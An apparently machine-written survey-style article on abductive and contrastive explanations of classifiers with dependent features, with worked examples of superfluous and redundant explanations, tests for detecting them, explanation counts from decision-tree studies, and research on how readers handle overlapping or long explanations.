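# Superfluous and Redundant Explanations of Classifiers with Dependent Features

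## Sufficient explanations and dependent features

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application. People subject to such decisions often want to know the reasons for them, and may have a legal right to an explanation. One kind of explanation, based on logic, is a short list of facts about the input that guarantees the decision whatever the rest of the input is. Methods for computing these explanations normally assume that each fact can change independently of the others, but in most real data some cannot. For example, only women can be pregnant, and every husband is married. When the computation ignores these dependencies, an explanation can be correct but superfluous, because its facts guarantee the decision only through their connection to facts the classifier uses, or redundant, because it is a special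 case of another explanation.

### Abductive explanations

A feature is an input variable, such as sex or occupation. A literal is a feature with a given value ("sex = female"), and an instance is a complete assignment, with one literal for every feature. A sufficient explanation of a decision is a set of literals from the instance that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. The whole instance is always a sufficient explanation of its own decision, but a useless one, so researchers work with abductive explanations (AXps), which are sufficient explanations that are no longer sufficient if any literal is removed.

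Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, write κ for the classifier, x for the instance, 𝔽 for the set of all instances, and E(y) for "y agrees with every literal in E". A set of literals E taken from x is then a sufficient explanation of κ(x) when

∀y ∈ 𝔽: E(y) → κ(y) = κ(x)

and it is an AXp when no proper subset of E meets the same condition.

The smallest example in "Superfluous and Redundant Explanations of Classifiers with Dependent Features" has two features, f1 and f2, each with value 0 or 1, and a classifier that outputs 1 when at least one of them equals 1.

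| Input (f1, f2) | Decision | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} |
| (0, 1) | 1 | {f2 = 1} |
| (1, 0) | 1 | {f1 = 1} |
| (1, 1) | 1 | {f1 = 1} and {f2 = 1} |

On input (1, 1), either literal alone guarantees output 1, so the two AXps are {f1 = 1} and {f2 = 1}. The pair {f1 = 1, f2 = 1} is also sufficient, but it is not an AXp because it is not minimal. On input (0, 0), neither literal is sufficient alone, because changing the other feature to 1 changes the output. The only AXp is {f1 = 0, f2 = 0}.

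No literal can be removed from an AXp, but it is not necessarily the shortest AXp. For example, with the classifier f1 ∨ (f2 ∧ f3), the input (1, 1, 1) has the AXps {f1 = 1} and {f2 = 1, f3 = 1}, which have lengths one and two.

A contrastive explanation (CXp) answers the companion question, "why not otherwise?" It is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to flip the decision while the others stay fixed. For "f1 or f2" on input (0, 0), {f1} and {f2} are both CXps. On (1, 1), the only CXp is {f1, f2}, since both values must change to flip the output.

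*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) introduced these sets to work on classifiers and called them prime-implicant explanations, after a notion from Boolean logic that fault-diagnosis researchers had long used. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) derived them from abduction, the inference from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it, and extended them to any model that one can encode as logical constraints, including neural networks. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) renamed them "sufficient reasons" and proved that every decision has at least one.

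### The deletion procedure

An algorithm can find one AXp by starting from the whole instance and trying to drop each literal in turn. It leaves a literal out if the remaining literals still guarantee the decision, and puts it back otherwise.

A college-admission example from Darwiche and Hirth shows the steps. Their classifier admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and has at least one of an earlier application, a high grade average, or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before, has a low average and has work experience. The procedure keeps the exam literal because an applicant who failed the exam but matched Greg in every other respect would be rejected. It drops the earlier application because the exam and work experience still guarantee admission, and it drops the low average for the same reason. It keeps work experience because only the exam would remain without it,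 and the classifier rejects a first-time applicant with a pass, a low average and no experience. The procedure returns {passed the exam, has work experience}. If it had tested work experience before the earlier application, it would have returned {passed the exam, applied before}, which is Greg's other AXp.

One pass over the literals is enough, because a literal that is kept after its test never needs to be tested again. If a set of literals fails to guarantee the decision, every subset of it fails too, since any counterexample to the full set is also a counterexample to the subset.

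Testing whether a literal can be removed is the hard step, and Ignatiev and colleagues use a constraint solver for it. They encode the model as a formula and use the solver to search for an input that keeps the remaining literals but receives a different class. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the literal can be removed. This takes one solver call per literal, whereas finding the shortest explanation can take exponentially many. The procedure is still in use. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes it for boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees), with each path through a tree written as an if-then formula.

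The order of removal can substantially change an explanation's length. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, ran a deletion search on 512 numerical features taken from inside an image classifier. Removing features in their original order left explanations of about 434 features on average. A greedy rule that chose each removal to keep the predicted class as far ahead as possible left about 354, but took roughly 65 times as long.

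### Inputs that cannot occur

Dependent features cause trouble because the quantifier in the formula, "whatever values the other features take", runs over all of 𝔽, which includes every combination of values that one can write down. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that a formal explainer therefore has to check combinations that never appear in practice.

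The example comes from a simplified version of a well-known census dataset. A married man with a high-school education works in sales for 40 to 45 hours a week, his relationship status is "husband", and the model predicts an income of at least 50,000. The only AXp consists of his education, marital status, occupation and relationship status. It contains both "married" and "husband", even though the second implies the first, because of how the deletion procedure works. When the procedure tries to drop "married", the solver searches for a husband with some other marital status whom the model places below 50,000. It finds one, so "married" stays in the explanation, even though no such person can exist.

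A constraint is a rule that determines which combinations of feature values are possible. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) defines it as a set of allowed instances, which a logical formula can describe. A possible input is an instance that satisfies all the constraints. A dependency is a constraint of the form "if these values hold, those values hold too".

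An AXp computed over all of 𝔽 remains true when some inputs turn out to be impossible, because its guarantee covers every instance, including the possible ones. However, it may not be minimal over the possible inputs. The procedure may have kept a literal only because of an impossible counterexample, as with the husband, and a constrained explanation (AXpc), which needs to hold only over the possible inputs, could omit that literal. A contrastive explanation (CXp) can describe a change that is itself impossible. In the census example, marital status alone is a CXp, which implies that the man could have changed the prediction by ceasing to be married while remaining a husband.

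Cooper and Amgoud distinguish constraints that rule out combinations ("men cannot be pregnant") from dependencies between values ("a person who is pregnant is necessarily a woman"). The distinction is useful, but these two examples are logically equivalent. Let f1 = 1 mean "woman" and f2 = 1 mean "pregnant". The first example rules out the combination f1 = 0, f2 = 1. The second means that f2 = 1 implies f1 = 1, which fails only for that same combination. Both leave the other three of the four inputs possible. "Whoever is a man is not pregnant" is a third way to state the same fact.

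Yu and colleagues note that a single logical clause with k parts can be read as k different if-then rules. From the census data they extract "if married and male, then husband". The same clause yields "if married and not a husband, then female" and "if male and not a husband, then not married". These rules are logically equivalent, so counting them separately counts the same piece of knowledge three times.

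For yes/no features, a rule that forbids a combination of two or more values can always be written as a dependency. This isn't always possible for features with more than two values. In Cooper and Amgoud's definition of a dependency, specific feature values imply other specific values. Nobody has a birthday on 30 February, but knowing that the day is 30 still leaves eleven possible months, so it doesn't imply a specific one.

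### Where dependencies come from

Some dependencies come from the way engineers prepare data rather than from the world. A one-hot encoding replaces a feature with one yes/no column per value, exactly one of which equals 1. Gorji and Rubin give the months as an example. Twelve columns allow 4,096 combinations, but only 12 of them represent months. Suppose a classifier outputs "summer" when the column for June, July or August equals 1, and we want to explain why it classifies a January record as "not summer". The set {January = 1} is not a sufficient explanation, because 𝔽 also contains a record in which January and July both equal 1. The only AXp is {June = 0, July = 0, August = 0}.

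Thresholds on one number have a similar effect. A small tree in Chagas and colleagues tests whether Age ≥ 30 and, on another branch, whether Age ≥ 25. If each test becomes a separate yes/no feature, the first implies the second, and one of the four combinations would require a person to be at least 30 and under 25. Ten thresholds on a single number give 1,024 combinations, of which only 11 are possible. Chagas and colleagues avoid this dependency by keeping Age as one real-valued variable, so the solver's arithmetic excludes the impossible combinations without any added constraint.

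Other dependencies come from rules made by people. Gorji and Rubin construct a classifier that shortlists computer-science graduates for interview based on which of four courses they took (Logic, Knowledge Representation, Probability and Artificial Intelligence). The school requires every student to take Probability or Logic. Artificial Intelligence requires Probability, and Knowledge Representation requires Artificial Intelligence or Logic. These rules allow 9 of the 16 combinations of courses. For a shortlisted student who took only Probability and Artificial Intelligence, the sole AXp is "Probability, Artificial Intelligence, no Logic". Probability is included because the classifier would reject two hypothetical students who took Artificial Intelligence without Probability, which the school's rules forbid.

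Features can also depend on each other because of biology, professional practice or commercial rules. Pregnancy is the standard biological example. For professional practice, Gorji and Rubin mention drugs that doctors never prescribe together. Commercial rules create dependencies in product configurators, where a buyer must choose exactly one of two base models.

Gorji and Rubin treat all constraints as hard, meaning that no input ever violates them. This assumption is safe for a one-hot encoding, which rules out exceptions by construction. It is less safe for other constraints, because a prerequisite can be waived and doctors could start prescribing together two drugs that they have never combined before.

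### Image concepts in 2026

The assumption of free variation used for tabular data also appears in work on images. Concept-based explainers explain an image classifier's decision using concepts a person can name, such as "harbour" or "forest", instead of pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) locates each concept as a direction in the network's internal representation of an image and erases the concept by removing the component along that direction. It defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of concepts that preserves the predicted class for every combination of the remaining concepts, each either present or erased. The vocabularies hold 150 to 300 concepts, and the definition does not restrict which of them can appear together.

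In practice, Canizales and colleagues avoid testing every combination by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original class. The test then needs only a single pass, with every concept outside the candidate erased at once. For the candidate {harbour}, that pass uses a representation that keeps "harbour" and erases everything else in the vocabulary, including concepts closely tied to harbours. The test does not consider whether any photograph could produce such a representation. Canizales and colleagues do note that removing one concept may also shift the strength of others, which is some sign of these ties.

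Hoarau and colleagues use the 512 features mentioned above as concepts. Each is the output of one neuron and lies between 0 and 1. Their test fixes the chosen neurons and moves each of the others separately to the value that most favours a rival class. They also observe that several neurons can encode the same concept, and consider this redundancy "harmless in practice". It does not affect the guarantee, but it may matter for minimality. Two neurons that always rise and fall together never take opposite values in the running network, but the test allows them to, so it may keep both where one would have been enough.

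Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, likewise set each omitted concept to its own worst value. The theory behind their model assumes that every combination of concept scores has a positive probability density. If so, no input in their setting is impossible, though some are improbable. The assumption is doubtful for scores such as "markings and lanes for traffic" and "on-ramps and off-ramps", which are computed from the same satellite picture of a highway.

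## How to recognise superfluous and redundant explanations

Cooper and Amgoud describe three faults that come from dependent features. Explanations can be superfluous, they can be redundant, and the number of unnecessary explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. The paper shows each fault on a classifier small enough to check by hand.

### Superfluous explanations

Take a classifier with two yes/no features, f1 and f2, that outputs 1 when f1 = 0 and ignores f2. Suppose that f1 = 1 forces f2 = 1, so the input (1, 0) is impossible.

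| Input (f1, f2) | Possible? | Output of "not f1" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 1 |
| (0, 1) | yes | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 0 |

On input (0, 0), the classifier outputs 1 because f1 = 0. {f2 = 0} also guarantees output 1 over the possible inputs, since (0, 0) is the only possible input with f2 = 0. Neither set contains the other, so both {f1 = 0} and {f2 = 0} are constrained explanations (AXpcs). Cooper and Amgoud call {f2 = 0} superfluous. It is correct only because f2 = 0 implies f1 = 0, and f1 is the only feature the classifier uses.

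The workshop slides *Coverage-based explanations for classifiers* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2022) give a more familiar example. A classifier outputs 1 for anyone with a bachelor's degree, and everyone with a master's degree also has a bachelor's. For a person with both, "has a master's degree" is an AXpc, although the classifier does not use that feature.

### Redundant explanations

The example for redundancy is a classifier that outputs 1 for anyone who is female or pregnant.

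| Input | Possible? | Output of "female or pregnant" |
|---|---|---|
| male, not pregnant | yes | 0 |
| male, pregnant | no | 1 |
| female, not pregnant | yes | 1 |
| female, pregnant | yes | 1 |

For a pregnant woman, {female} and {pregnant} each guarantee the output, and here the classifier uses both features. But {pregnant} adds nothing once {female} is listed, because an explanation that holds for all women also holds for pregnant women.

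For every possible input, this classifier gives the same output as one that checks only for "female". The two would differ only on a pregnant man, who cannot exist, so it is debatable whether "superfluous" can be defined from a classifier's behaviour on possible inputs alone.

### An exponential number of explanations

A single dependency can create many superfluous explanations. Cooper and Amgoud's example has n yes/no features, and the classifier outputs the value of the last one, fₙ. A constraint makes fₙ = 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ (n/2 rounded down) of the other n − 1 features equal 1. With n = 5, f₅ = 1 exactly when at least two of f₁ to f₄ equal 1. Of the 32 inputs, 16 are possible.

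| Number of 1s among f1 to f4 | Possible inputs | f5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the input where all five features equal 1, {f5 = 1} is the obvious explanation. Any two of the other literals, such as {f1 = 1, f2 = 1}, also guarantee the output because they force f5 = 1. Each pair is minimal, since one of its literals alone is not enough. All six pairs are superfluous. {f5 = 1} applies to 11 possible inputs, while each pair applies to only four of those 11.

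In general, the number of superfluous explanations is the number of ways to choose ⌊n/2⌋ features from n − 1, which is 184,756 for n = 21 and 155,117,520 for n = 31. Cooper and Amgoud write "n choose ⌊n/2⌋" in both the 2023 conference version and the later full version of their paper. That formula would give 10 instead of 6 for n = 5. It is a slip, because their construction excludes fₙ from the features to choose from.

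### Two ways to ignore a dependency

One way to ignore dependencies is to compute AXps over all inputs. Another is to compute explanations over only the possible inputs but compare them only by set inclusion, so that an explanation is discarded only if a proper subset of its literals would be enough. The second method produces a different list from the first. It accounts for which inputs can occur, but ignores that one literal can imply another.

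| Classifier and input | AXps over all inputs | AXpcs over the possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| "not f1" on (0, 0) | {f1 = 0} | {f1 = 0}, {f2 = 0} |
| "female or pregnant" on a pregnant woman | {female}, {pregnant} | {female}, {pregnant} |
| "f5" on (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | {f5 = 1} | {f5 = 1} and six pairs |

The redundant pair exists over all inputs and remains when the inputs are restricted. The superfluous explanations appear only after the restriction, because fewer inputs mean fewer counterexamples, so more sets of literals guarantee the decision. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every AXp contains an AXpc, so the restriction can only shorten existing explanations. However, not every AXpc is part of an AXp, and {f2 = 0} is an example of one that isn't.

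The same thing can happen with a classifier trained on real data. In *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2022) trained a decision tree on records of head-injury patients to predict their condition after six months. A one-hot encoding turned age into seven yes/no columns, one per age group. For one patient, the prediction's only AXp over all inputs was {not age group 6, not age group 7, motor category 5, pupil category 1}. Over the possible inputs, it also had the AXp {age group 1, motor category 5, pupil category 1}. Anyone in age group 1 is outside groups 6 and 7, so the new explanation is a special case of the old one.

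Gorji and Rubin report both explanations anyway. The new one is shorter but applies to fewer patients, and they find no basis for preferring either without further assumptions. Calling the new explanation redundant therefore assumes that generality matters more than brevity.

### Comparing explanations in pairs

A practitioner can find redundant explanations by checking, for each pair E1 and E2 on the list, whether either implies the other under the constraints. If E2 implies E1, then E1 subsumes E2, which means that E1 applies to every possible input to which E2 applies. If only E2 implies E1, E2 is redundant. If each implies the other, they have the same content and the list needs only one of them. If neither implies the other, both should stay.

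A constraint solver can check whether E2 implies E1 one literal at a time. For each literal in E1, it searches for an input that satisfies the constraints and has all the literals of E2 but lacks this one. If no such input exists for any literal in E1, E2 implies E1. The searches don't involve the classifier, so the test works the same way for a small decision tree and a large neural network.

The workshop slides contain a good test case. A master's course in computer science admits applicants who meet three conditions:

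- They have a degree in computer science, mathematics or electrical engineering.
- They scored at least 60 in the final exam or have at least a year of work experience.
- They have taken a class in programming or algorithmics.

Under the constraints, everyone with a computer-science degree has taken programming and algorithmics, and everyone who has taken both classes and scored at least 60 has one of the three degrees. An applicant with a computer-science degree, a mark of 65, both classes and no work experience is admitted. The AXpcs are {computer-science degree, mark of 65} and {mark of 65, programming, algorithmics}. The first implies the second because everyone with the degree has taken both classes, but the converse fails because an applicant who satisfies the second could have a degree in mathematics. The first explanation is therefore redundant, even though it is shorter.

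Explanations can overlap without being redundant. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank's classifier that grants a loan to anyone who earns at least $40,000, and to anyone who earns at least $30,000 and has repaid a previous loan. Alice earns $45,000 and has repaid a loan, so both conditions explain her result. An income of at least $40,000 implies one of at least $30,000, but it doesn't imply a repaid loan. Neither explanation implies the other, so both belong on the list.

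| First explanation | Second explanation | Which implies which? | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| {female} | {pregnant} | second implies first | {female} |
| {computer-science degree, mark of 65} | {mark of 65, programming, algorithmics} | first implies second | the second |
| {computer-science degree, mark of 65, programming} | {computer-science degree, mark of 65, algorithmics} | each implies the other | either one |
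| {income ≥ $40,000} | {income ≥ $30,000, repaid a loan} | neither | both |

The third row lists the same applicant's AXps over all inputs. Everyone with the degree has taken both classes, so these explanations describe the same applicants, even though they seem to give different reasons. Gorji and Rubin suggest checking each pair for such equivalence. That check alone would leave both {female} and {pregnant} on the list, because being pregnant implies being female but not the reverse.

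The pairwise test has two practical limits. A list of 7 explanations requires 42 checks, counting both directions, but the 184,757 explanations in the example with n = 21 would require about 34 billion. The test also needs at least two explanations, so it misses the fault if an explainer returns only {f2 = 0} for the classifier "not f1".

### Checking each feature

The superfluous explanations above are also special cases of other explanations, so the pairwise test finds them when the list is complete, but it doesn't distinguish them from redundant explanations like {pregnant}. A second test does this by checking, for each feature in an explanation, whether changing that feature alone can ever change the classifier's output. If it can't, the classifier doesn't use the feature, and the feature can help guarantee the output only through a dependency between features.

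The test for whether a classifier depends on a feature must cover all inputs, including impossible ones. Changing "pregnant" from no to yes changes the output of "female or pregnant" only for a man, which produces an impossible input, a pregnant man. Excluding such inputs would lead to the wrong conclusion that the output doesn't depend on pregnancy. With "not f1", changing f2 doesn't change the output for any input, possible or not.

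If no branch of a decision tree tests a feature, that feature cannot affect the output, so inspecting the tree is enough in many cases. For other models, a solver can search for two inputs that differ only in a given feature but receive different outputs. The result depends on the classifier, not on the decision being explained, so one search per feature is enough for all explanations.

A feature can matter for some decisions and still be irrelevant to the one at hand. Suppose a scholarship requires doctoral applicants to have a bachelor's degree and requires master's applicants not to have a master's degree. A doctoral applicant with both degrees is eligible. Since a master's degree implies a bachelor's, {doctoral applicant, has a master's degree} is an AXpc. The feature test does not flag this explanation because having a master's degree affects the outcome for master's applicants, even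 though the rule does not use it for doctoral applicants.

A stricter test is whether the literal occurs in any AXp of this particular decision over all inputs. "Has a master's degree" does not, since the only AXp is {doctoral applicant, has a bachelor's degree}. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can find every literal that occurs in at least one AXp of a decision tree's output, without listing the AXps.

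An explanation that either feature test flags deserves a closer look before anyone deletes it. The month classifier described earlier uses only the columns for June, July and August, so both tests flag the explanation {January = 1} for "not summer". Most readers would still prefer it to being told that the month is not June, July or August.

### Unnecessary literals inside one explanation

Researchers use the word "redundancy" for two different problems, one between explanations and one inside a single explanation. The second arises in decision trees, where people often explain an output by listing every test on the path from the root to the leaf. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) show that such a path often contains literals that the decision does not need.

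One example from Izza and colleagues is a tree with five yes/no features, built by a tool that searches for small, interpretable trees. The input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) follows a path that tests all five features, but the values of the third and fifth alone guarantee the output. The researchers check this by trying all eight combinations of the other three features, and the output is 1 every time. Three of the path's five literals (60%) are therefore unnecessary.

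They also prove that a decision tree sometimes cannot avoid paths with unnecessary literals. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 when at least one of m features equals 1. A tree for it can stop as soon as it finds a 1, but it has to continue after each 0. Whatever the order of the tests, one path consists of m − 1 zeros followed by a 1. The final literal is a sufficient explanation by itself, so when m = 10, the other nine are unnecessary. This excess comes from the structure of the tree and not from dependencies, since the features in this proof can vary freely.

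Unnecessary literals are common in practice. Izza and colleagues found them on 55% to 75% of the paths in published trees from methods that aim for the smallest or sparsest tree. In some trees trained on larger datasets, a path had more than seven times as many unnecessary features as necessary ones. The deletion procedure removes unnecessary literals in polynomial time on decision trees. But it cannot repair a redundant list such as {female} and {pregnant}, because each explanation has only one literal and that literal cannot be removed.

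Dependencies can also make a literal inside an explanation unnecessary. If Alice's explanation were {income ≥ $40,000, income ≥ $30,000}, the second literal would follow from the first. According to a proposition in *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*, an AXpc never includes such a literal. A contrastive explanation (CXp), however, can be wrong without such a literal. One of Alice's CXps consists of both income conditions, because with her repaid loan held fixed, the bank refuses her only if both become false. If only income ≥ $40,000 became false, she would earn between $30,000 and $40,000 and would still get the loan because she repaid the last one.

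Cooper and Amgoud state the distinction as formal properties. Irreducibility requires every literal in an explanation to be necessary. Independence rules out lists in which one explanation implies another but not the reverse, and non-equivalence rules out lists in which two explanations imply each other. AXpcs satisfy irreducibility but can violate the other two properties, so a list of them can contain redundant explanations even though each one is minimal.

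The paper's comparison table also lists AXps over all inputs as irreducible and non-equivalent, but both properties hold only if impossible inputs count. If a classifier requires a person to be both female and pregnant, the only AXp over all inputs is {female, pregnant}, but "female" is unnecessary over the possible inputs. The two admission explanations that differ only in "programming" and "algorithmics" are both AXps over all inputs, but they are equivalent over the possible inputs.

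### How many explanations real classifiers produce

Audemard and colleagues counted the AXps of individual decisions made by trees trained on 90 standard datasets. They trained ten trees per dataset, without limiting their depth, and drew up to 100 test inputs for each tree. They report detailed results for 12 of the larger datasets, and the table shows five of these.

| Dataset | Average nodes per tree | Median AXps per decision | Most AXps for one decision | Median number of shortest AXps |
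|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 1,230 | 16 | 444 | 2 |
| contraceptive | 1,252 | 20.5 | 4,272 | 2 |
| recidivism | 13,829 | 10,387 | 9,734,080 | 2 |
| spambase | 536 | 15,712 | 2,535,069,312 | 4 |
| handwritten 3s and 8s | 507 | 14,849,376 | 16,922,386,736,640 | 32 |

For a loan dataset, the median was about 459 trillion. The same decisions had a median of only 157 CXps and three shortest AXps. Tree size is a poor guide to the number of explanations, since the spambase trees are less than half as large as the compas trees but have a median count almost a thousand times higher.

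A decision can have a very long list of explanations even when its features are independent, so these counts do not measure how many explanations are redundant. Suppose a classifier has ten pairs of independent features and outputs 1 when every pair contains at least one 1. If all 20 features equal 1, an AXp consists of one literal from each pair, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 AXps, none of which implies another. Audemard and colleagues prove that a decision can have exponentially many explanations even in a very shallow tree.

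Still, some of the measured explanations may well repeat each other. The learning algorithm split numerical features into threshold conditions, such as "at least 25" and "at least 30", and Audemard and colleagues counted explanations as if these conditions were independent. They did not measure how many explanations would remain after accounting for the links between thresholds.

In an example small enough to work through, Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise finished games of tic-tac-toe in which X has three in a row. Each square has two yes/no features, one for X and one for O. For a board with X across the top row, the decision has eight AXps over all inputs. One of them includes both the condition that the first square has an X and the condition that it does not have an O.

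When we add the constraint that no square contains both symbols, four of the eight AXps become special cases or longer versions of a single new explanation with four literals: X in each of the top three squares, and no O in the middle of the bottom row. The last literal is needed because the learned tree is not perfect. The pairwise test removes three AXps when applied to the original eight.

Gorji and Rubin then added the rules of play, under which X moves first and the players take turns. This produced another explanation for the same board: three particular squares are empty, and the bottom-right square has an O. This explanation guarantees the tree's decision that X has three in a row, even though it includes no square with an X.

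## What a redundant list does to its reader

Superfluous and redundant explanations are logically correct, so whether they do harm depends on how people read them. Suppose a bank's classifier refuses a loan to anyone who missed a payment in the past year and uses no other feature. The bank's records also show whether the applicant defaulted, which means missing three payments in a row during that year. Anyone who defaulted therefore also missed a payment, so the two features are dependent. Ben's record shows both, and the bank refuses him. Over the possible inputs, his refusal has two constrained explanations (AXpcs), {missed a payment} and {defaulted}, and the second is superfluous.

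### Four possible mistakes

Ben may count one reason twice and think the case against him is stronger than it is. A loan officer could make the same mistake when judging whether an error in the records would overturn the refusal. If the two reasons were independent, the refusal would stand even if one of them turned out to be false. But if Ben never missed a payment, he never defaulted either, so neither explanation would hold.

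Ben may also come to believe that the bank bases its decision on defaults, a feature that the classifier never uses.

This belief could lead him to contest the wrong thing. Suppose he missed two payments, not three, and spends months getting the default removed from his record. The bank then refuses him again because of the two missed payments. A careful reader of the full list could have predicted this, since each explanation is sufficient on its own. The risk is greater when the software returns only the explanation {defaulted}.

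Finally, he may give up on a long list. Suppose the records also have a column for each month, and Ben missed payments in five of them. Each of those five columns guarantees a refusal, so the list grows from two explanations to seven, and six of them are special cases of {missed a payment}. With a few hundred such entries, most people would probably stop reading before finding the one that matters.

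All four mistakes are plausible, but a limited search found no user study of abductive explanations and no experiment comparing lists filtered for dependencies with unfiltered ones. The claim that redundant lists confuse people therefore rests on research into related questions, mainly how people handle overlapping evidence and long explanations.

### Overlapping evidence

The best evidence on double counting comes from economics. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate how many items an imaginary container held and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, noisy estimate. One group saw these estimates directly. The other group saw A's estimate and three reports, each averaging A's estimate with B's, C's or D's. The researchers told participants how the reports were made.

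In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the original estimates by doubling each report and subtracting 12, which would also give them an average of 7.75. Someone who averaged the four reports directly would get about 9.9, because each one includes A's estimate.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (fully corrects for the overlap) to 1 (ignores it).

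| Version of the task | People per group | Median score, overlapping reports | Median score, independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Triple the stakes | 47 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Revised design with a fourth report | 48 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trading in an experimental market | 144 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Simpler version | 47 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Higher stakes made almost no difference, and people did not improve over the ten rounds. A model with two types of people, fitted to the baseline and high-stakes data, placed about 17% of participants close to the correct answer and 83% much nearer to ignoring the overlap completely. In Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 working paper, many people also made the error with more natural material, treating related forecasts of German economic growth in two newspaper articles as separate evidence.

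Ben's list has a similar structure, because "defaulted" already implies that he missed a payment. However, in the simpler version, shown in the last row of the table, the typical participant made no error, although individuals varied widely. A list of two short explanations with an obvious connection is closer to that version than to the baseline, so most people may see that a default involves missed payments. Double counting seems more likely when the list is long or when only a specialist would know the connection.

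*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to people who use AI advice. The paper presents a mathematical model, not an experiment, in which a person treats their own evidence and the AI's as independent although the two overlap. Because of the overlap, the advice adds less new information than it appears to, and the person gives the shared evidence too much weight. For example, a loan officer who already knows about Ben's missed payments might treat {defaulted} as new evidence.

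Repetition may also make a claim more believable. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes an experiment in which people rated the truth of general statements over several sessions. Their average ratings rose for repeated statements, whether true or false, and fell slightly for the others. Kliegr and colleagues argue that reading many overlapping rules will strengthen a reader's belief in the part the rules share.

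If so, the two admission explanations {computer-science degree, mark of 65} and {mark of 65, programming, algorithmics} could make a reader overrate the importance of the mark, which appears in both. The argument applies less well to Ben, whose two explanations have no literal in common. Kliegr and colleagues did not test it on machine-learning rules, and they call for experiments that would.

### Long explanations

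Two early experiments measured the burden that a longer explanation puts on its reader. Both used invented tasks about aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues gave people a set of if-then rules, a few facts about an alien and a recommended meal or medicine, and asked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues added two tasks, in which people either chose the recommendation themselves or judged whether changing one fact would change whether a given recommendation was right.

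| | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 600 | 900 |
| People included in the analysis | 452 | 367 |
| Number of rules shown | 2, 6 or 10 | 2, 5 or 10 |
| Extra time per added rule | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| Effect of more rules on accuracy | slight decline | none that was significant |

At these rates, participants in the first experiment took about half a minute longer with ten rules than with two. In the second, they took eight or nine seconds longer, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two domains. People were also less satisfied with longer sets of rules. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which may explain why length mostly affected time.

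Repeating the same conditions in several rules had a smaller effect than adding rules that introduced new concepts. Each repetition added about two seconds in the first experiment and had no significant effect on time in the second. This is some evidence that repetition alone is not a heavy burden, though the experiments repeated conditions rather than whole reasons.

The third task in the later experiment, answering what-if questions, most resembles Ben's decision about which record to contest. In the part of the experiment that varied length, Lage and colleagues found that people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer these questions than to choose a recommendation, and answered them less accurately. So readers struggle to work out the effect of a change even when the rules they see are complete and correct.

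These results transfer only partly to lists of abductive explanations. The participants were looking for the one rule that applied to the alien, whereas every explanation on Ben's list applies to him. The experiments are also weak evidence about whether readers give up on long lists. Both teams excluded people who failed the practice questions, and in the later experiment the exclusions removed 533 of the 900 recruits. Those excluded may well have included people who lose patience with long lists. The remaining participants were paid at the end, which gave them a reason to keep reading that a refused applicant doesn't have.

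Length can affect trust as well as speed. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a statement of the model's confidence (about 9 words).

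Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person gives a correct answer more confidence than an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference. A loan officer reading an abductive explanation still has to judge whether the classifier's decision was a good one, even though the explanation cannot be wrong about the classifier in the way a language model's explanation can be wrong about physics. A longer list could raise the officer's confidence in that decision without adding anything relevant.

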